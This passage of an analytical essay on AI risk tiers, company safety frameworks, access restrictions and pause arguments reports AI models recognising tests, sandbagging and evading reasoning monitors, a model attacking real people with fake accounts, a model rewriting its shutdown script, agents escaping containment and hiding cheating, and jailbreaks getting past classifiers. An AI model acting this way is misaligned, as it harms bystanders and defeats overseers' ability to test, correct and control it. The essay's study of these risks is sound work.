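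The baseline is hard to measure. Progress has to be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. The longer AI does part of the research, the older the data on the fastest rate without its help becomes.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that pace would mean making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers would therefore have to triple the pace of the part they contribute. This is one reason why, as Anthropic also points out, a company could make its researchers twice as productive and still not double its progress.

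The company must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the increase. If it buys more chips, hires more people and uses better AI in the same year, it will find it hard to separate their effects. The weapons trial had a control group to isolate what the model added, but Anthropic has no comparison group doing the same research without AI.

The other part of the threshold is whether an AI system could replace Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost. The company could test this fully only by taking its staff off the work, even though this part sounds more concrete.

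Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and wrote in July that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The wording also seems to reverse the burden of proof. The threshold counts as met if the company determines that one of the conditions holds, whereas Claude Opus 4 got stricter safeguards because Anthropic could not show that it was below the relevant threshold. The rule allows the company to act on progress that it expects but hasn't yet observed, and to treat automation as the cause when that is only plausible. Even so, a model could more easily keep its lower rating when the evidence is unclear.

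### Combining severity and likelihood

Some ratings combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood, without depending on a single ability. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a severity scale with five levels, which it defines for ten kinds of harm. These are the definitions for physical and financial harm:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
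|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

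The other categories include privacy, civil rights and damage to democracy. When an event causes several kinds of harm, it is rated at the highest level any of them reaches. The financial definitions have a gap, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level. The American state laws use "catastrophic" more loosely than MIT's scale does. An incident that killed 60 people or one that cost $2 billion could count as catastrophic under those laws, but on MIT's scale the first would be "substantial" and the second "severe".

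MIT FutureTech asked experts to spread 100 points across the five levels for each of 24 AI risks, according to how likely each level of harm was from 2025 to 2030. The experts had to assume that companies and governments added no new precautions. The researchers also defined a second scenario with practical, cost-effective precautions, and the difference between the two scenarios gives a rough idea of how much extra care would help.

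Spreading the points across levels is better than choosing a single level because it can show that a risk will probably do little damage but has a small chance of killing millions. But the levels are too wide for calculating expected deaths precisely. A 1% chance of "severe" harm could mean anywhere from about one expected death to 10,000. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the experts give catastrophe no points and the other half give it 20, the average is 10, an estimate none of them gave.

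MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a version of the scale, with 13 kinds of harm, to past incidents. A language model reads the reports and assigns the levels. Its ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. The reports are voluntary, so they may not be representative, and the tracker leaves out harms that build up gradually over many events, such as lost jobs.

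### What is wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix gives a grade to each combination of severity and likelihood. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox described a basic flaw in the method, which is that it can grade a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A risk that is low on both scales gets a low grade, and one that is high on only one gets a medium grade. A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 gets a low grade, and its expected harm is 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.10 gets a medium grade, but its expected harm is only 0.05, about a fifth as much.

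The matrix gives a medium grade both when severity is 0.51 and likelihood is 0.10, and when the two values are swapped. If people care more about disasters than expected harm suggests, that might justify the grade in the first case, where the risk is severe but unlikely. It can't explain the same grade in the second case, where the harm is more likely but much less severe.

The problem is worse when more severe harms are less likely, which is probably common in AI. Suppose likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. Risks with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are then low on both scales and get a low grade, though their expected harm is between 0.125 and about 0.14. All the other risks get a medium grade, though their expected harm is at most 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks the smaller risks above the larger ones, and Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. A finer grid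 reduces these errors but can't remove them, because risks in the same cell can still differ in size.

### The Oxford proposal for common tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common approach to rating AI systems, based on a meeting of experts organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It defines tiers by expected harm and attaches mitigations to each tier in advance. Where possible, a developer would estimate the probability of a given amount of damage. Caputo and colleagues think this might work for cyberattacks, because there are records of past incidents and minor attacks will probably come before major ones. If these estimates would be too uncertain, the developer would use representative scenarios, or tests of the system's abilities if scenarios were also impractical.

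The Oxford proposal includes a matrix, though its cells are meant to correspond to quantities. In one example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm is acceptable, as is a 1% chance of a serious one, but a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one is not. To avoid Cox's problem, a rater would have to base the tier on the estimated harm and use the matrix only as an illustration.

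The proposal's treatment of error may be its more useful part. Developers would add a buffer for uncertainty, so a borderline system would go into the higher tier. The buffer would be larger where measurements were poor and at the more dangerous tiers. Developers would also repeat the rating, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release, since a new jailbreak or more skilled attackers can raise the risk from a model that hasn't changed.

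Caputo and colleagues suggest that companies could choose their own mitigations if these reduced the risk enough, or that regulators could require particular ones. Letting companies choose is cheaper because they can look for the least expensive way to meet the requirement. But it works only if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces risk. Until that is possible, fixed rules seem safer for precautions that almost any dangerous model needs, such as protection against theft.

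### How well the companies' documents score

In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rates the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria are drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers first scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

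Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would have earned 75% but the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored nothing for internal audits, and none had a proper process for discovering kinds of risk not already on its list.

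These scores measure what companies promised, not how safe they were, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. The researchers checked whether thresholds existed, but not whether the companies had set them at sensible levels. The ranking also depends on the method. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

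### When companies rate themselves

A company has a financial reason to avoid a high rating. The classifiers for ASL-3 use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, and stricter levels can delay a release. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be greatest for the most capable systems, which are also the most dangerous. A company can get a lower rating without falsifying a test, by choosing an easier threshold, putting less effort into bringing out the model's abilities, or interpreting mixed results generously.

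A company can also remove a threshold from its framework. A draft of the framework at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer included those thresholds, according to the SaferAI study. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether xAI removed them because of Grok 4.

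Anthropic's own executives have the final say on its ratings, and the company tries to limit this conflict of interest by letting more people see the evidence. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the full risk reports. Most of them now receive a version with a few redactions, because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive, but at least 200 employees receive the full reports. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic says it will not use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

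For outside reviews, Anthropic says it will choose experts with no financial interest in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve these experts, who may publish their disagreements. The reviews are a safeguard against careless or self-serving ratings, but Anthropic is required to get them only in limited circumstances. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check of whether it has followed its own procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether its ratings are right.

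### Models that recognise tests

Even an honest company can get a rating wrong if the model behaves differently during tests. The model might deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or act well on a test of behaviour only because it has recognised the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026), reported more signs that the model could recognise evaluations. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

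A model can also do real damage because it treats a real situation as a test. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, encountered such a case in July 2026 while testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

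In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

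Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real. That seems right, since the same reasoning preceded an attack on a real person. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised a test is weaker evidence, because it may not continue outside the test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

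Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, so it can't guarantee that it will always be able to show that models are safe. For models that automate research, it recommends treating much of the evidence as suspect, because AI systems may have produced it. This standard is sensible, but it means ratings will become harder to establish as models become more dangerous.

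### What outside testers can see

Independent testers could catch some of these errors if they had enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At the lowest level, testers can only send requests and read the answers, and they get little background information. At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal activity and learn more about how the company built and tested it. At the highest level, they can examine the internals fully and train the model further to see what it might do.

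More access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. For example, testers who can read a model's written reasoning can better distinguish a refusal or a deliberately poor performance from a real lack of ability. Testers also need enough time. A thorough assessment can take more than 20 working days, but the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wider access could allow leaks and take up employees' time, but Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage both problems with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

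Sometimes testers get no access to a model before its release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. American organisations did get to vet the model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quoted the company as saying that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the American government to widen access. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra model that week.

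Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold their next models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to a *Politico* report summarised in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The companies could again share new models, but they didn't have to.

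Losing an outside tester can leave a rating incomplete. When Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4, it ran no chemical weapons tests itself and relied on the British and American institutes for them. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US Department of Energy, which shared only general findings with the company for reasons of secrecy.

A government tester isn't necessarily independent either. The American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

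## Who is allowed to use a system at each level?

After rating a system, a developer has to decide who may use it. The options range from letting anyone download the weights to not building the system at all. As access narrows, the developer has more control over how people use the system, but fewer people benefit from it.

### Six steps of access

| Who has access | What the developer can monitor | What it can block or take back | Crawford level it suits |
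|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | Only what users make public | Nothing, once people have copies | 4, or 3 if one malicious user can do only limited harm |
| Anyone, through an open online service | Requests and answers | Requests, accounts or the whole model, though banned users may return under new names | 3 |
| Identified users | Requests and answers, linked to a real person or company | Requests, accounts or the whole model, with bans that are harder to evade | 3, where misuse could do more harm |
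| Vetted organisations | Their use, partly through records they keep themselves | An organisation's access, under a contract | 2 |
| The developer's own staff | Almost everything, including the model's internal activity | All use, unless a thief copies the weights or the model evades control | 2, if only the developer can take enough care |
| Nobody, because the developer doesn't build the system | – | – | 1 |

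Taking back access only prevents future use. If a customer has already saved instructions for a weapon, closing the account doesn't delete them from the customer's computer.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot prevent its future use. It also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into the model, because they are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Other people can then combine the altered model with new tools and pass it on. The developer's tests of the original therefore provide little information about the copies people use.

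The developer of an online service can fix a weakness for every user at once, but often doesn't know who those users are. This became a problem for Anthropic in June 2026, when the American government barred foreigners from using two of its models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. If it had known who its users were, it could have kept serving Americans. But identifying users would have reduced their privacy, which matters to people who ask a chatbot about their health or their marriage.

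A company can also combine these steps by offering a filtered model to the public, removing some of the filters for vetted organisations, and keeping a stronger model for its own staff.

### DeepSeek's tiers for publishing weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will continue to publish weights but will approve them separately from its online service. A model that is safe enough for the service may therefore never be released for download.

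DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, whose weights their developers keep. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be unusually dangerous in one area. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

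| Tier | The model's ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin and the committee approves |

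A red line is a limit that the remaining risk must not reach. DeepSeek numbers its tiers in the opposite order to Crawford, so its L1 is the least dangerous tier.

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the model don't get them. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

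The tiers are based on marginal risk, so their limits move as other models improve. Suppose the strongest downloadable model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new model that scores 60 is in L2. If DeepSeek releases it for download, the next model to score 59 is in L1 and needs no red-line analysis. If closed models then reach 100, a model that scores 85 is in L2, though it would have been in L3 before. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download a better one. But a series of such releases could greatly increase the total risk, as Ziosi and colleagues warned about marginal comparisons in general.

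DeepSeek has a partial answer to this problem. The journalist 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The company also assesses whether a model tends to use a dangerous ability. This assessment is more useful for judging misalignment than misuse, because a criminal with the weights can retrain the model to use the ability.

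If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Reliably removing an ability would be the best solution for open weights, but Shah and colleagues considered this technically elusive in 2025.

The policy leaves much to the company's judgement. The ethics committee has at least seven members, including people from the model and product teams, who may want a release to go ahead. DeepSeek requires the teams that test a model to be independent of those that release it, but ChinaTechNews notes that the policy has no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit the company to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. If DeepSeek published an L3 model, outsiders might be unable to check why it had made the exception.

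### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

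Fable's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic does this to create a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still finds only routine material. A dangerous jailbreak would have to get much further. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Three days after the release, the government applied the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. With the researchers' method, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

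Anthropic argued in reply that the bypass posed little marginal risk because it gave attackers almost nothing new. It reported that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other people can repeat the test on the publicly available models.

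The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, says they operate and defend critical infrastructure. The export controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration.

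Fable came back with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is for one known method, so it doesn't show how well Fable would withstand unreported methods. Anthropic also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, but doesn't say how much more often.

Even a small increase in the share of harmless requests that are blocked can affect many people, because most users are harmless. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests is malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it blocks 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 100 harmless requests for every malicious one. Anthropic reduces the inconvenience by passing blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer still gets an answer, though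 perhaps a worse one.

The June dispute also led Anthropic to propose a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. With a common scale, a government could at least say how severe a jailbreak must be before it withdraws a model from every user.

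Anthropic has kept both versions since then. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic says that Fable is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable's users can be careless because Anthropic's filters provide much of the protection, so Fable suits Crawford level 3. Mythos needs the trained and accountable users of level 2.

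### Letting defenders go first

Google used a similar division but changed it over time. At the end of September 2026, it gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that these experts got the model without its cyber guardrails.

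On 13 October, about two weeks after the limited release, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Moon (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* that the model also went into Google's Gemini app and search engine. The public version presumably has the guardrails that the vetted group was allowed to work without.

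Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the strict terms of the scheme that gave early users access. Google checks an organisation's security history and ethical record before admitting it. The organisation may give access only to its own teams for cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing (breaking into systems with permission to find weaknesses). It must keep track of what those employees do and may not share or resell access. Google therefore relies on each organisation to watch its own staff, which is probably reasonable for a national cyber agency and less so for a small contractor.

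The scheme began on 2 September with an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and had more than 650 partners by then. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) justifies the scheme as an "adaptation window", in which defenders can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. Argon had reportedly already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

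If defenders use the time well, the same model will need less care later. Crawford's level 4 depends on the world's defences, so each flaw that defenders repair brings the model a little closer to that level.

The repairs have to be nearly complete, however, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose each hospital has five flaws that a model can find, and defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each one, independently of the others. About 59% of hospitals (0.9^5) would then have fixed all five, and attackers could still break into the other 41%. If the chance of fixing each flaw were 99%, attackers could break into about 5% of hospitals.

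Two weeks seems very short for defenders to repair their systems. Hospitals have to test a repair before they install it, and some run equipment that they can't easily switch off. Google's partners had about six weeks if the time with the earlier model counts, and guardrails on the public version would extend the partners' advantage for as long as the guardrails worked. But a company that wants to move a model towards level 4 should probably decide when to widen access based on how many systems defenders have repaired, and not only on how much time has passed.

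Giving defenders early access also works much better for software than for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes months at best and people have to agree to take it. Early access helps even less with misalignment, because the defenders would be using the system that might act against them.

### Access that narrows as capability rises

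Toh and Jain propose to make such decisions systematically. Their principle is that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase, and that it should also depend on how safe the system has proved to be. They define three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** is for students, teachers and the public. Developers deliberately limit its ability, so people can use it anonymously and download the weights.
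- **AI for Exploration** is for research and business. Users may have to register and prove their identity, and the controls become stricter as ability increases. Some of these models could still have open weights.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** is for vetted organisations with a legitimate need. They use it under agreements that provide for identification, records and withdrawal of access, and nobody may publish the weights.

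The ceiling above the third tier is the level of capability and autonomy beyond which people could not keep effective control. Toh and Jain think nobody should build or use a system above this ceiling, however few people have access to it.

To place a system, an assessor gives it a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of intended use and demonstrated safety. The system goes in the highest tier that any measure indicates:

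tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)

The highest score sets the tier, so a system that scores 2, 3, 1 and 2 goes in tier 3. This stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability with good results elsewhere, or from lowering a powerful system's tier by calling it "educational". But the rule can also be too strict. Autonomy pushes a system that works for long periods with delegated authority towards the top tier. This would include a modest assistant that handles somebody's email for a week, and restricting that to vetted organisations hardly seems sensible.

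Toh and Jain also express the principle as a limit on risk:

permitted access = the widest access at which expected harm stays at or below the tolerable limit

In their model, wider access increases harm because it weakens the developer's control. The formula is consistent with the earlier example based on Crawford's scale, in which a limit of one expected death a year allowed 10,000 users. If a misaligned system would do intolerable harm however few people used it, restricting access cannot satisfy the formula, and the system belongs above the ceiling.

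Companies already restrict access as systems become more capable, but mostly under their own rules. Toh and Jain would prefer national AI safety institutes to assign the tiers, using criteria published by an international standards body. They acknowledge that their proposal depends on these institutions working well and on tests that are still immature. They give no figures for the tolerable limit or the ceiling, so two institutes could apply the same formula and reach opposite decisions.

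### The case against restricting access

The first worry is that if only a few companies and their chosen partners can use the most capable systems, they gain a power advantage over everyone else. DeepSeek argues that open weights make people less dependent on any single provider. The events of June support this argument, because one government order made Fable's users worldwide lose the model on the same day, and nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from them.

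Open weights don't spread power evenly, though. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people need enough computing power to run them, which for the largest models may mean a data centre. Toh and Jain reply that a broad middle tier, together with access for vetted researchers and auditors, would reduce the concentration of power but not remove it. Moving decisions from companies to public institutes would help with commercial favouritism but give governments more control. Whether companies or public institutes decide, it would help to have published criteria and a right of appeal, which people who lose access now generally lack.

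Restrictions also shut out people with good reasons to use a system. Poireault's magazine reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts were urging the American government to lift its ban on Fable and Mythos. Even without a ban, defenders and attackers often make the same request, because both want to find flaws. Large organisations can apply for unfiltered access, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not have a security team or an account manager.

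Companies have tried to help such people. Google lets any of its cloud customers use its repair tool, CodeMender, with publicly available models. It has also given $36 million to 35 clinics that offer free security help to hospitals, schools and local utilities. Toh and Jain want auditors and researchers who look for faults to have access in both upper tiers. These measures help, but a researcher studying how a model's safeguards fail may need to retrain the model, which a filtered service doesn't allow. Open weights remain much better for this kind of work, at least for models whose worst misuse would be tolerable.

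Finally, a company may restrict its own model while somebody else publishes a similar one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. In blind tests by developers, the model had ranked first on a leaderboard for programming the parts of a website that users see. Its release shows how quickly a very capable model can become available to everyone, though the leaderboard result doesn't show that it matches Mythos at breaking into computers.

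Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish them regardless. They argue that restrictions still make the spread of frontier models more expensive and less common. A delay can also be valuable if defenders use it to repair flaws, but otherwise it only postpones the attacks. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, a six-month delay leaves attackers only an eighth of the flaws to find.

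Once the weights of an equally capable model are public, a company gains little safety by restricting its own model, and it should probably relax the rules that mainly inconvenience honest users. It needs to compare the models on the specific dangerous ability, as DeepSeek does, because a downloadable model that writes excellent websites may be no help in making a virus.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

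Short of not building a system, the strictest limit on access is to let only the developer's staff use it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

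Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Anthropic's reply is right about misalignment and theft, since both are dangers even when a model has no customers. Employees may also give a model more dangerous work than the public would, such as writing the company's security software or helping to train the next model.

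Still, internal use removes the danger from malicious customers, and the company can isolate the model from the internet and shut it down without cutting off customers. If the main danger is that a stranger will ask for help with a weapon, an internal model is much safer than a public one. The employees worried instead about models that are hard to contain in tests, which are dangerous to the company itself.

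Internal use also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to notice. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable's safeguards, but they could not have tested a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, but management can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. If a company relies on an internal model for research, the managers who judge the model's safety have a strong reason to keep using it. The public bears some of the risk but gets none of the direct benefit, and the company may pull further ahead of everyone else.

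OpenAI's framework also covers internal use, because it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model whether or not the company plans to release it. If those safeguards don't work, restricting access further cannot solve the problem. Some insiders in the Axios report thought the problems were fixable, while others said training should stop.

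## If no one can use advanced AI safely, should its development stop?

The insiders who told Axios that training should stop were close to proposing an unconditional stop, which would halt the development of more capable AI now, whatever tests of particular systems show. People often make the case for this in a single step. Crawford summarised the "doom" position that way: AI is at level 1, and therefore development should stop. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

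1. Sufficiently advanced AI is at Crawford level 1, so nobody could use it safely with the methods available now.
2. Nobody will find good enough methods before somebody builds such a system.
3. Somebody will build one unless development stops.
4. Stopping is feasible, and it would cost less than the expected harm.

If all four are true, developers should stop building more capable AI.

Crawford's scale supplies the wording of the first premise. It also helps with the second if each rating dates the system and the methods of controlling it separately. But defining level 1 doesn't show that anything belongs there. The scale has no bearing on the last two premises, because how dangerous something is doesn't settle whether a ban on it would work or what drawbacks the ban would have. American law, for example, puts heroin in its strictest schedule, but people still buy it.

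The argument also needs a reason to stop now, since most people who accept the first premise apply it to future systems. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI borrows an answer from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it will come as early as it could. This is too strong as a general rule, because it would justify almost any expense to prepare for an unlikely early disaster. It makes more sense when acting too late is far worse than acting too early.

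### Can careful developers manage the risk?

The best-known case for the first two premises is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that nobody can tell from a model's weights what the system will aim for.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the human taste for sweetness. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that taste like sugar and provide almost no energy. Similarly, an AI system that serves people well while it is weak might pursue something quite different once it has more options. A superintelligent system with such aims could come into conflict with people without hating them, because it would have uses for the energy and materials they need,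 and they might try to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think the system would win.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise by arguing that developers won't get a second chance. Engineers usually learn from failures, and AI developers can do the same with systems that are too weak to take over. But no test can fully reproduce the situation of the first system that is strong enough to do so, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be able to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They also think the present understanding of AI is closer to alchemy than to engineering.

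There may be little time to improve it. Bensinger and colleagues, who set out MIRI's position, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took another two decades.

The opposing view is that advanced AI is at Crawford level 2, so careful developers can manage the risk. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, bases her optimism on what she calls the white box argument. Developers can read and change every number in an AI model, whereas parents can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to the numbers would most improve the score, makes that change and repeats. Belrose expects training to remove a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan doesn't help a model get good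 scores from human judges.

Belrose also expects progress to be gradual. If each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, developers can notice problems and fix them, and use well-tested older models to help align the new ones. They would then have many tries at alignment instead of one. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in ability.

The white box argument seems too optimistic because researchers can read every number in a model without understanding what the numbers do. Training penalises a bad aim only if it lowers the score. A model that behaves well only to get through training scores the same as one that would behave well anywhere. One reader of the essay made a similar objection, adding that researchers couldn't reliably tell the two apart with their tools.

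More recent evidence also counts against the argument. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Training had evidently not removed this behaviour. But the agents weren't trying to take over the world, and better containment might have stopped them. The attack is stronger evidence that OpenAI wasn't careful enough than that no developer could be careful enough.

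### How hard is alignment?

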